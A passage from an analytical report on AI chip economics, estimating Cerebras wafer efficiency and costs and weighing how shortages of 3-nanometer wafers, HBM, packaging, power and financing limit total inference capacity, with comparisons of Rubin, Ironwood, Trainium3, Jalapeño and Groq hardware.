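The operator also chooses the ratio of prefill chips to wafers at purchase and is bound to it for five years or more, whereas GPUs can switch between prefill and decode, as Xie and colleagues point out. James Wang, a Cerebras product marketing director, acknowledged in a blog post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that most customers run a mix of workloads that need different ratios.

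Cerebras may also face competition from its partner, since Amazon's Trainium3SR does the same job without Cerebras's wafers.

### Tokens per joule and per dollar

Cerebras publishes no total throughput for a complete system at a stated speed, so any efficiency figure has to be pieced together. The best starting point is the DeepSeek V4 Pro calculation. Xie and colleagues estimate that the 40 wafers draw about 1 megawatt and cost over $20 million. The power figure matches that of the CS-3, and the dollar figure is only slightly above the cost of parts. The estimate below assumes that all 256 requests are always active, that the hardware lasts five years, and that electricity, building and upkeep cost $200 an hour.

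| Assumed speed per user (tokens/s) | Total tokens/s | Tokens per joule | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 76,800 | 0.08 | $2.38 |
| 750 | 192,000 | 0.19 | $0.95 |
| 2,000 | 512,000 | 0.51 | $0.36 |

The middle row uses the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, and nobody outside the companies knows how many users shared the system at that speed. The table also leaves out prefill. If prefill takes 80% of the wafers' time, the middle row's efficiency drops to about 0.04 tokens per joule and its cost rises to $4.75 per million tokens. Without prefill, a wafer price of $1 million instead of $500,000 would raise the row's cost from $0.95 to $1.61 per million tokens.

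The wafers' range of 0.04 to 0.19 tokens per joule is narrow enough for a rough comparison. In OpenAI's tests on DeepSeek R1, a smaller model, the GB300 produced about 1.3 output tokens per joule of rated chip power at its slowest and most efficient setting, 7 to 34 times as many as the wafers. At 169 tokens per second, its top speed without speculative decoding, the GB300 produced only 0.013 tokens per joule. The wafers would produce 3 to 15 times as many while serving each user more than four times as fast. Rubin's fastest setting, 350 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1, cost $4.18 per million output tokens, near the top of the Cerebras range. Wafers, like Groq's chips, thus look competitive for very fast service but wasteful for bulk work.

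CS-4 should reduce cost per token much more than energy per token. It doubles the speed for about the same cost of parts but draws 1.7 to 1.9 times as much power, so tokens per joule rise by only 5–20%. Cerebras nevertheless claims up to ten times CS-3's throughput per watt, based on internal benchmarks and projections. Most of that gain probably comes from moving prefill to other chips. Multiplying AMD's factor of five by the hardware gain gives at most six, which leaves the rest of the claimed tenfold gain unexplained.

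Cerebras's target for CS-5, due in 2027, is 3 million tokens per second per megawatt on the largest models, or 3 tokens per joule. This would be at least 15 times the estimates for CS-3. CS-5 will have a new wafer, but newer manufacturing processes barely shrink SRAM, so any extra memory would have to take space from the cores. Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on the wafer in CS-6.

### OpenAI, Amazon and the size of the business

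OpenAI agreed in December 2025 to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity, which Cerebras is to deliver from 2026 to 2028. Cerebras (2026) values the deal at more than $20 billion. OpenAI has an option to buy another 1.25 gigawatts. Before allowing for cooling, 750 megawatts would power about 30,000 CS-3 wafers at 25 kilowatts each, or roughly 17,000 CS-4 wafers, which use more power.

OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion, which Cerebras can repay in computing capacity, and received warrants for 33.4 million shares at almost no cost. Many of the warrants vest only as Cerebras delivers capacity. Xie and colleagues calculate that OpenAI could own up to 12% of the company.

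The contract shifts Cerebras's dependence from two customers in Abu Dhabi to OpenAI. TNW's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that the technology group G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, both in Abu Dhabi, accounted for about 86% of revenue in 2025. OpenAI accounted for essentially all of the $24.6 billion in contracted future revenue at the end of that year. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that this total had risen only to $26 billion by September 2026, despite deals with Amazon and Oracle. 杨 reports in *Cerebras电话会* that the total included nothing from Amazon as of August, so Amazon's eventual purchases could be large or small. A Microsoft deal, signed in October, should begin to produce revenue in early 2027.

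Actual service is still at an early stage. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $211 million, including $142 million from cloud and other services. If OpenAI pays $20 billion to use 750 megawatts for three or four years, Cerebras earns $7–9 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, the cloud revenue corresponds to roughly 65–85 megawatts in use, about a tenth of what OpenAI has ordered. Cerebras expects to have more than 600 megawatts of data-center capacity live or under contract by the end of 2027.

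Even OpenAI's full Cerebras order is smaller than one large GPU campus. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was planned for about 1.2 gigawatts, 60% more than Cerebras is due to deliver over three years. Anthropic has committed to as much as 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips* reports that the first gigawatt should come online in the first half of 2027.

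## Whether specialized chips escape the shortages of wafers, memory and packaging

Most AI accelerators need three things that very few companies make: leading-edge logic wafers for their processor dies, HBM, and advanced packaging. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity to produce the wafers, and the HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The packaging must connect the processor and memory with far denser wiring than ordinary packaging provides. TSMC does this with CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which places the dies side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring called an interposer.

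A company that designs its own accelerator therefore waits for the same wafers, memory and packaging as Nvidia. If one of these inputs is scarce enough to limit how many accelerators the world can make, a new design adds serving capacity only if it produces more tokens per wafer or per stack of memory.

### From packaging to memory to wafers

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025. They used only about 12% of its advanced logic, meaning wafers made on 3- to 5-nanometer processes.

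The estimate starts with the number of each chip sold, which Epoch AI infers mostly from company revenue, and adds the chips in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. Epoch AI then uses die sizes, memory capacities and manufacturing yields to calculate how much of each input the chips used. To estimate wafer supply, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, $8.0 billion of 3-nanometer revenue at $20,000 per wafer implies 400,000 wafers. It takes HBM supply from the memory makers' figures and CoWoS supply from analysts' reports, because TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS supply. A more detailed version of the data gives slightly lower shares, about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic. Epoch AI doesn't track Meta, Microsoft or Groq.

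With a 90% share of HBM and CoWoS, AI companies had almost nobody left to outbid for more. That share doesn't prove a shortage, since both have few uses outside AI. AI companies could still outbid makers of phone and PC chips for logic wafers, which is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic the softer limit for that period.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures show the strain moving from packaging to memory. The four companies used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity around the turn of 2025, then 83–86% once TSMC had expanded it. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. HBM accounted for 60% of the $52 billion they spent on chip components that year.

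In March 2026, Chiam, Xie and Wang argued in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that 3-nanometer wafers had become the main limit. In their model for SemiAnalysis, AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, because they exclude the 5-nanometer family, which made most of the AI chips of 2025, and include the processors and network chips that surround accelerators. Still, the change is real, because nearly all the main accelerator families are moving to the 3-nanometer process at about the same time.

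TSMC couldn't increase output quickly. Its capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, and it has to build cleanrooms before it can install more machines. Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for two years. AI companies can still take wafers from phone makers, but that source is running out. Raising their share of the same output from 60% to 86% would give AI companies 43% more wafers. After that, taking every remaining wafer would add only 16%, so further growth has to come from new factories or newer processes.

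### The tightest limit in late 2026

TSMC's managers said in January 2026 that its wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The company has since added capacity, and TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) puts 3-nanometer output at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. That is 20–30% above Epoch AI's figure for late 2025, but still too low to meet demand. In July, TSMC described plans to build three more 3-nanometer factories and convert 5-nanometer tools (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

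Most of the relief from these shortages will not come before the second half of 2027. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that TSMC's second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027 and another in Tainan in the first half of 2028. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even after checking whether its customers will have the electricity and money to use the chips (박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*).

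Memory makers describe a worse shortage. In October, SK Hynix said that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply and that its HBM and other DRAM were effectively sold out through 2029 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The company expects the shortage to continue until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The reported demand is weak evidence by itself, because buyers who fear a shortage often ask for more than they need, and SK Hynix benefits if its products seem scarce. There is stronger evidence in its operating margin, which reached 80%, compared with about 60% at TSMC, and in the five-year contracts with deposits that large buyers have signed.

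Changes to Nvidia's chips are better evidence. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reports that Nvidia quietly edited Rubin's specifications. *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* (PCWPlus) reports that the memory bandwidth of each GPU fell from 22 to 19.2 TB/s. SemiAnalysis had warned in March that memory makers were struggling to produce HBM4 at the speeds Nvidia wanted. A lower target lets Nvidia use memory stacks that it would otherwise have to reject.

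Nvidia is also reportedly planning shorter memory stacks for Rubin Ultra, the next version of the chip, with eight layers of DRAM instead of 12. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) attributes the change to cost. SK Hynix's managers said such changes were a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply. The DRAM dies in two 12-layer stacks can make three 8-layer stacks. Each stack has its own connection to the processor, so the same dies could supply up to 50% more bandwidth. Decode would benefit, but each processor would have less room for KV caches. Using the extra stacks would also take more processors and more packaging.

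High-bandwidth memory (HBM) looks like the tightest limit in late 2026, with 3-nanometer wafers close behind, because Nvidia would have less reason to economize on memory if processor dies were clearly scarcer. However, no public source ranks the memory and wafer shortages on a common measure.

Packaging is probably the least severe of the three shortages. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found it still in short supply in September, but capacity is growing fast. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) puts TSMC's capacity at around 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and an estimated 130,000 by the end of 2026, with a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Chip designers also have alternatives to TSMC. Amkor and ASE can do similar work, and Google and Amazon have begun using Intel's packaging for some of their chips.

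Shortages of smaller parts can delay finished systems too. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reports that Broadcom is also short of optical components and circuit boards.

### The same wafers as Rubin or as TPUs

Google's Ironwood, Amazon's Trainium3 and Meta's newer MTIA chips use TSMC's 3-nanometer family of processes, as Nvidia's Rubin does. OpenAI's Jalapeño uses the same process and generation of HBM as Rubin. SemiAnalysis expects Google's eighth-generation TPUs to stay at 3 nanometers. If these TPUs instead use a 2-nanometer process, as some reports claim, they will draw on another TSMC process that is already in short supply.

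TSMC decides who gets its wafers. In September, it gave more 3-nanometer capacity to Annapurna, the Amazon division that designs Trainium chips. Such a decision can increase the total number of AI chips as long as phone makers are giving up wafers. By 2027, when AI chips will use nearly all the 3-nanometer output, more wafers for Trainium will mostly mean fewer for TPUs, Jalapeño or Rubin.

Chiam and colleagues calculated how many AI chips could be made from wafers planned for phones. Phone chips were due to use 437,000 wafers at the 3-nanometer node in 2026. A quarter of those, about 109,000, would be enough for about 0.7 million Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million Ironwood TPUs. Multiplying these chip counts by each chip's memory specifications gives the following totals.

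| | 0.7 million Rubin GPUs | 1.5 million Ironwood TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth at 22 and 7.37 TB/s per chip | 15.4 million TB/s | 11.1 million TB/s |
| Bandwidth with Rubin at 19.2 TB/s | 13.4 million TB/s | 11.1 million TB/s |
| HBM needed | 202 million GB | 288 million GB |
| Ordinary DRAM that the same memory wafers could make | about 800 million GB | about 860 million GB |

The wafers would yield more than twice as many chips if used for TPUs, but those chips would provide 17–28% less memory bandwidth in total and need about 40% more HBM. Rubin's advantage comes partly from its newer memory, HBM4, which is faster than Ironwood's HBM3E but takes up more of a memory factory's capacity per gigabyte. According to Chiam and colleagues, a gigabyte of HBM has needed about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and the ratio rises to nearly four with HBM4. At those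 ratios, the two options would use almost the same amount of memory-factory capacity (last row).

Benchmarks also favor Rubin, though no public test has run Rubin and Ironwood on the same model. At ordinary speeds, a Rubin costs about twice as much per hour as a GB200, but its tokens cost about a third less, so it must produce roughly three times as many tokens per hour. An Ironwood produces about as many as a B200, which is nearly the same GPU as the one in a GB200. By this rough measure, 0.7 million Rubins would do the work of 2.1 million Blackwell GPUs, and the Ironwood TPUs would do the work of 1.5 million.

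The figures imply about 6 Rubins or 14 Ironwoods per wafer, even though both packages contain two large compute dies, so the counts are uncertain. The Rubin count may include other 3-nanometer chips in its racks, such as CPUs and network switches. If it does, and the TPU count leaves out similar parts, Rubin's real advantage is larger. Part of the gap could also come from lower yields assumed for Rubin because it is new, and those yields should improve.

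TPU 8i would do better than Ironwood. If it needs about as much silicon per chip, 1.5 million of them would have 12.9 million TB/s of bandwidth, close to Rubin's revised total. But they would need 432 million GB of HBM, more than twice as much as the Rubins. The extra memory gives customers more room for long conversations, which can be worth having, but the HBM market is sold out.

Even the smaller amount would be hard to find. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply total HBM demand of about 4.3 billion GB in 2026, to which the Rubins would add 5% and the Ironwoods 7%. Weak sales of phones and PCs could free some memory as well as logic. A 25% fall in consumer shipments would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, but HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte, so the freed capacity could produce only 20–27% more HBM. Memory makers also have little reason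 to convert, because ordinary DRAM now earns them about as much as HBM. Chiam and colleagues consider a fall of 10–15% more likely, and memory makers have probably planned for it already.

### What a specialized design can save

Jalapeño does much better than Ironwood per wafer. Its single compute die has 15.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about 60% more than each of Rubin's two dies, which share 19.2 TB/s. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño also produced 67% more tokens per die than a GB300 at peak throughput, though the GB300 uses an older process. If wafers were the only limit, replacing GPUs with chips like Jalapeño could substantially raise the world's serving capacity.

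The gain is smaller if HBM is the limit. At current HBM4 speeds, Jalapeño needs six to eight stacks of memory to reach its bandwidth, and a GB300 has eight. At peak throughput on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño produces roughly 1,700–2,300 tokens per second per stack, and the GB300 produces 2,100. The same number of stacks would therefore produce about as many tokens at peak throughput with either chip, even though Jalapeño's stacks are newer and faster.

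The benefit of a specialized design under an HBM shortage depends on how fast customers want their answers. At 169 tokens per second per user, without speculative decoding, a Jalapeño produced about 50 times as many tokens as a GB300, because the GB300 spent most of its time waiting. Speculative decoding would narrow the gap, but a chip that wastes less of its memory bandwidth can serve more users from the same number of HBM stacks.

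### Chips that need no HBM

Groq's and Cerebras's processors use SRAM instead of HBM, so they avoid the HBM shortage and don't need CoWoS packaging. Groq 3 also avoids TSMC, because Samsung makes it on a 4-nanometer process.

Making chips at Samsung adds logic capacity that TSMC's customers weren't using, but other companies want that capacity too. Tesla has placed parts of two chip programs with Samsung, and Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that TSMC's shortages are pushing orders toward other manufacturers and packaging firms. Samsung's advantage as an alternative with spare capacity may shrink as its lines fill up.

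The larger problem is that these wafers provide little memory. Suppose Samsung makes 10,000 Groq wafers with 50 working chips each. Those 500,000 chips would fill almost 2,000 racks and hold 250,000 GB in total, as much as the HBM of about 870 Rubin GPUs. If each group of 62 chips ran Gemma 4 31B for one user at the speed measured in August, the chips would produce about 27 million tokens per second in total. Serving several users from each group would raise that total, perhaps several times over.

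For models with trillions of parameters, Groq chips work alongside Rubin GPUs, which need 3-nanometer wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging. The Groq chips can help a limited supply of Rubins produce more fast tokens, but they can't increase the number of users whose caches fit in HBM unless the model's weights had been taking up much of that memory.

OpenAI's published order with Cerebras is for 750 megawatts, which would power about 30,000 CS-3 wafers. At the earlier estimate of 0.04–0.19 tokens per joule, they would produce 30–140 million tokens per second. A GB300 produces about 1,800 output tokens per second on DeepSeek R1 in bulk service. If a Rubin produces twice that, the 0.7 million Rubins from the phone wafers would produce about 2.5 billion tokens per second. The Cerebras order would add 1–6% as much, though it would serve a larger model at much higher speeds per user.

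OpenAI's order from Cerebras takes 30,000 wafers over three years. TSMC makes the WSE-3 on its 5-nanometer process, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC produced about 576,000 wafers of that family in the last quarter of 2025, so the whole order equals about 5% of one quarter's output. The order still competes somewhat with Rubin for supply, because TSMC is converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer production. The same number of wafers would yield about 190,000 Rubin GPUs, which could produce several times as many bulk tokens as Cerebras's chips, but only if Nvidia could get the HBM. When HBM limits Nvidia, Cerebras's wafers add to total capacity instead of displacing GPUs.

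Using other chips for prefill brings back some of the dependence on scarce memory and wafers. The systems that Cerebras is building with Amazon and AMD process prompts on Trainium3 chips or AMD GPUs, both of which use HBM. AMD's current accelerators also use TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Prefill needs less HBM bandwidth than decode, so an operator could use cheaper or older memory for it, but the caches for long prompts still have to be stored.

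Even the SRAM systems compete for ordinary DRAM. A CS-3 comes with a companion server with 6,000 GB of it. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM4, which uses about as much wafer area as 1,150 GB of ordinary DRAM, plus 768 GB as its share of the rack's host memory. One Cerebras wafer and its server therefore use about as much memory production capacity as three Rubins. A Groq rack, with 12,000 GB of DDR5, uses about as much as six Rubins.

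The stacked DRAM expected in Groq's LP40 and Cerebras's CS-6 would make both companies depend even more on memory makers. If SK Hynix's forecast is right, DRAM will still be scarce when LP40 arrives in 2028.

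## When a better chip raises total capacity

A chip that produces more tokens per watt than a GPU adds nothing to the world's output if memory runs out before power does. To see when a better chip helps, work out how many tokens per second each input would allow and take the smallest result:

tokens per second = the smallest of

- power × tokens per joule
- wafers × tokens per second per wafer
- HBM × tokens per second per gigabyte
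- budget × tokens per second per dollar

Suppose an operator has enough power for 100 million tokens per second, enough wafers for 90 million, enough HBM for 80 million and enough money for 120 million. It can produce only 80 million, the limit set by HBM. A chip with 1.5 times the tokens per joule would raise the power limit to 150 million and leave output at 80 million. A chip with 1.5 times the tokens per gigabyte of HBM would raise the memory limit to 120 million, but output would rise only to 90 million, because wafers would then be the limit.

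All four ratios have to refer to the same speed per user.

### A mixed fleet

Suppose power limits capacity, GPUs produce 1 token per joule, and specialized chips produce 1.5. If the specialized chips use 30% of the power, average output is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.15 tokens per joule. If their share rises to 50%, the average becomes 1.25, a gain of about 9%. The gain is much smaller than 50% because only a fifth of the power moves from GPUs to specialized chips, and the fleet already included some specialized chips. Giving them all the power would raise output by about 30% over the original mix.

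Suppose wafers are the limit and both kinds of chip produce the same number of tokens per wafer. Raising the specialized chips' share of wafers from 30% to 50% then leaves total output unchanged. The operator uses less electricity, but it has no extra chips to power with what it saves.

The general rule, where *r* is the specialized chip's output per unit of the scarce input relative to the GPU's, is:

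gain = (*r* − 1) × increase in share ÷ (1 + (*r* − 1) × starting share)

The table applies the rule to real chips, using ratios from the benchmarks and estimates in earlier sections. In each row, the first chip's share of the scarce input rises from 30% to 50%.

| Scarce input | Chips compared | Output per unit of input (GPU = 1) | Change in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Jalapeño and GB300, bulk service | 1.3–1.5 | +6% to +9% |
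| HBM stacks | Jalapeño and GB300, bulk service | 0.8–1.1 | −4% to +2% |
| HBM gigabytes | Trainium3 and GB300, agent sessions | 1.8–2.1 | +13% to +16% |
| Wafers | Ironwood and Rubin | about 0.7 | −6% |
| Budget | Trainium3 and GB300, agent sessions | 2.0–2.3 | +15% to +18% |

In the AgentX test, Trainium3 produced about as many tokens as a GB300 with half as much HBM, or about twice as many per gigabyte. But Nvidia's own results for Rubin imply more than five times Trainium3's output per gigabyte, so putting memory into Trainium3 instead of Rubin would reduce total capacity.

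When two inputs are scarce, a mix of two kinds of chip can produce more than either kind alone. Suppose a GPU takes 2 units of power and produces 3 tokens, a custom chip takes 1 unit and produces 2 tokens, and each uses one wafer. With 150 units of power and 100 wafers, an all-GPU fleet runs out of power at 75 chips and produces 225 tokens. An all-custom fleet runs out of wafers at 100 chips and produces 200 tokens. Fifty of each would use up both inputs and produce 250 tokens. This is perhaps the best general argument that variety in chips adds capacity, though it applies only when both shortages occur together.

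### Is power the limit?

OpenAI is the best-known example of a company short of power. Shan and colleagues write that it designs for tokens per watt because it is limited by data-center power, not money or floor space. OpenAI makes a weaker claim in its own account of the results, calling performance per unit of power "the more useful standard" compared with performance per chip.

Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* makes the stronger claim that power is an "inescapable constraint" for the whole industry. At the Computex trade show in 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that for a company with one gigawatt, throughput per watt determines revenue. He also argued against choosing the wrong design just because its chips are cheaper. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view, since its GPUs are expensive and a buyer who can't get more power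 will pay a lot for more tokens per megawatt.

Still, a site's grid connection, cooling and backup generators each limit the power it can use, and an operator can usually buy GPUs sooner than a utility can supply more power. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas-fired generation a year in 2026 and 2027, with faster growth only from 2028. Goldman Sachs estimates that US data centers' power demand will rise by 25 GW in one year, from 41 GW in 2026 to 66 GW in 2027, according to the American Public Power Association.

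Developers have responded by building their own power plants. The AI company xAI relies heavily on power generated at its Colossus 2 data center because the grid connection lags far behind. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts 6.8 GW of generation that the developers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program, are building. On-site plants can also be delayed. One site planned for Oracle has slipped to 2029 because it lacks a gas pipeline, according to SemiAnalysis.

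Despite these problems, data centers are going up very quickly. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts 50 GW of new capacity in 2027, roughly as much as the world had built through 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner had guessed that only about 25 GW would open. In reply, the paper cites 40 campuses with more than 24 GW due in 2027, most of them over half finished and with electrical and cooling equipment already in place. Hundreds of other sites are in advanced construction, so 25 GW looks low unless many of them are delayed.

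Some of the planned capacity will probably not arrive on time. When Goldman Sachs made its forecast, developers had scheduled 36.3 GW of US additions for 2027, over four times the 8.5 GW they completed in 2025. SemiAnalysis itself later concluded that the US midterm elections had delayed 5.8 GW due in late 2027 and early 2028. But subtracting all 5.8 GW from the 2027 forecast would still leave 44 GW. Longer-range estimates have also been rising. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts US capacity at 118 GW in 2030, 52% more than the firm forecast seven months earlier.

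A developer can also relax a power limit by paying more. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts power generation at about 7% of a data center's cost, so paying twice as much for faster delivery would raise the total cost by only 7%. A chip that needs a third less power saves a developer who can do this a few percent of the project's cost, but it raises output by half for one who can't get more power at any price. The value of tokens per joule therefore depends mostly on whether extra power is available, and much less on what it costs.

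### The case that chips run out first

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues argued that large cloud companies would have spent more if they could have bought more chips. SemiAnalysis had asked every smaller cloud company it knew for a small cluster and found none available, and rents were rising even for Hopper GPUs. A power shortage could also explain high rents, because it also keeps new GPUs out of service, so the argument depends more on the shortages of wafers and memory described in the previous section.

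By October, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis ranked substrates, the small boards that connect a chip package to the circuit board, among the worst shortages. According to 李's *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, he thinks they are holding back both accelerators and ordinary processors because Japanese suppliers have been cautious about expanding. Patel considers power easier to deal with, since developers can install gas turbines, engines or fuel cells on site. There is no quick substitute for new chip factories, and most of the added capacity should come in 2028 and 2029.

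A rough calculation also suggests that chips may not fill all the buildings due in 2027. SemiAnalysis expects buyers to spend $627 billion on accelerators that year, according to 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, use a cost of $50 billion per gigawatt for a complete data center, while 李 gives more than $60 billion. If accelerators make up half of that cost (an assumption), $627 billion would fill 21–25 GW of the 50 GW due. The real gap is smaller, because some of the 50 GW will hold ordinary servers and custom chips cost less per gigawatt. Buyers may also spend less because they can't raise the money, so the gap doesn't prove there is a chip shortage.

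OpenAI can be short of power while the world is short of memory. Jalapeño gets more tokens from each megawatt, so a company with a fixed power supply has good reason to build it. But suppose every Jalapeño uses HBM that would otherwise have gone into a GPU at a site with power to spare, and both chips get about as many tokens from each stack of HBM. Then other operators lose about as much bulk output as OpenAI gains. The world's output could still rise at high speeds per user, where Jalapeño uses its memory much better.

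### Supplier margins

Tokens per dollar can improve without the chip changing. In late 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that an hour on Ironwood cost Google about 44% less than an hour on GB200, but cost an outside customer who also paid Google's margin at most 30% less.

Nvidia's margin leaves room for much larger changes. The company's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), so about $25 of every $100 in sales covered the cost of its products. If Nvidia lowered its prices until the margin was 60%, a product that had sold for $100 would sell for about $63.

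The price cut's effect on capacity depends on supply. If chips make up half of a data center's cost, the cut lowers the project's total cost by 19%, and the same budget can build 23% more. But if TSMC and the memory makers can't supply more parts, the number of chips stays the same. Buyers then keep money that Nvidia would otherwise have earned, but the world can't serve more tokens than before.

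Buyers with money left over may also compete for the scarce parts and push up their prices. 李 cites reported gross margins of 88–90% for memory makers, which suggests that much of the money in AI hardware already goes to the suppliers of the scarcest parts. A company with its own custom chip avoids Nvidia's margin but still has to buy memory. Memory makers can spend their profits on new factories, which may add capacity after 2028 but will add none before then.

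Nvidia's profits also pay for supply. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company's commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion in November. 李 reports that Nvidia supports some computing clusters through arrangements such as revenue sharing, and that Broadcom lets Anthropic pay for chips in something like installments. If Nvidia's margin fell, some of this support might shrink, and buyers would spend part of their savings replacing it.

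### Has competition made GPUs cheaper?

Large customers have used the alternatives to bargain. The best example is OpenAI, which saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet before it had installed any TPUs. Friar (2026) writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that OpenAI deliberately keeps a choice of suppliers, partly to "maintain pricing discipline".

Patel and colleagues think Nvidia invested in such customers instead of cutting prices because a price cut would have lowered its gross margin and alarmed investors. A small company that buys ten servers gets no such investment, and the published margin doesn't reflect what the investments cost Nvidia. The 74.8% margin therefore shows that competition has not yet forced down Nvidia's prices in general, but Nvidia may still have made large concessions to a few buyers.

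Rental prices have changed more. Hopper rents were climbing in March, but in November prices for newer chips were cut. 马 (2026), in *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象*, reports that SpaceX, which rents out computing capacity, cut its rates for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs by 20–35%. Figures in Parekh's *AI* (2026) imply a cut of about 29%. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on a group of SpaceX's H200s, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

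Custom chips are only one possible cause of lower GPU rents in the United States. New US export rules, including limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, may leave more GPUs for American customers. That would lower rents by moving chips from one group of users to another. 马 reports that SemiAnalysis names both the export rules and next year's growth in Google's and Amazon's chips as reasons for a possible US surplus.

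Lower rents don't by themselves take GPUs out of service. A GB300 uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rack, so at an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 14 cents an hour. An owner who has already paid for it will keep renting it out even if the rent is far below the full cost of owning it. In the short run, cheaper custom chips therefore add to the capacity of the GPUs already installed, and mainly put orders for new GPUs at risk.

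SemiAnalysis has also lowered its forecasts of Nvidia's prices several years from now. According to 马, it cut its estimate of the average price of Feynman, a coming GPU generation, from about $110,000 to $98,000, and its estimate for the generation after that from $191,000 to $118,000. These forecasts conflict somewhat with the near-term news, because Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year ending in early 2028, which sounds more like an increase than a discount.

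### When money is short

Financing AI data centers became harder in the autumn of 2026. 李 reports that unsecured bonds from CoreWeave and similar cloud companies were yielding nearly 15%. Builders other than the largest cloud companies account for almost half of planned construction, and many can't borrow without a long-term purchase commitment from one of those largest companies. Even Meta and Google were using up much of their free cash flow.

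Interest on a data center can cost far more than its electricity. If the owner of a gigawatt data center borrowed its full $50 billion cost, first-year interest would be $3 billion at 6% and $7.5 billion at 15%. Electricity to run it all year would cost about $0.6 billion at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rise in interest alone is about seven times the electricity bill, so a borrower facing the higher rate has a strong reason to choose cheaper hardware.

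A lower margin can also raise total capacity when budgets are the binding limit. If servers sit unsold because buyers lack money, a price cut puts more of them to work, even though the chips are no better. Trainium3's lead over the GB300 came almost entirely from price, and in this case all of that lead would add to total capacity. In the example from the table, the total would rise by 15–18%, provided Amazon could make enough chips and passed the saving on to its customers.

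But unsold servers are only weak evidence that money has become the limit. Their owners may lack buildings with power, or customers may be waiting for Rubin. Demand for tokens at current prices may also have fallen short, which the four-limit model leaves out because it counts what chips could serve, not what people will pay for. In that case, a more efficient chip or a cheaper loan would raise the number of tokens served only if it led to lower prices and more use.

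SemiAnalysis gives two main reasons for cutting its spending forecast in November, according to 456X Semi-AI. AI labs' revenue grew more slowly than expected in the third quarter, and investors became more cautious about data centers, especially those without a large cloud company behind them. The election delays mattered less. Both main reasons concern money, whereas in March the firm thought silicon was holding spending back.

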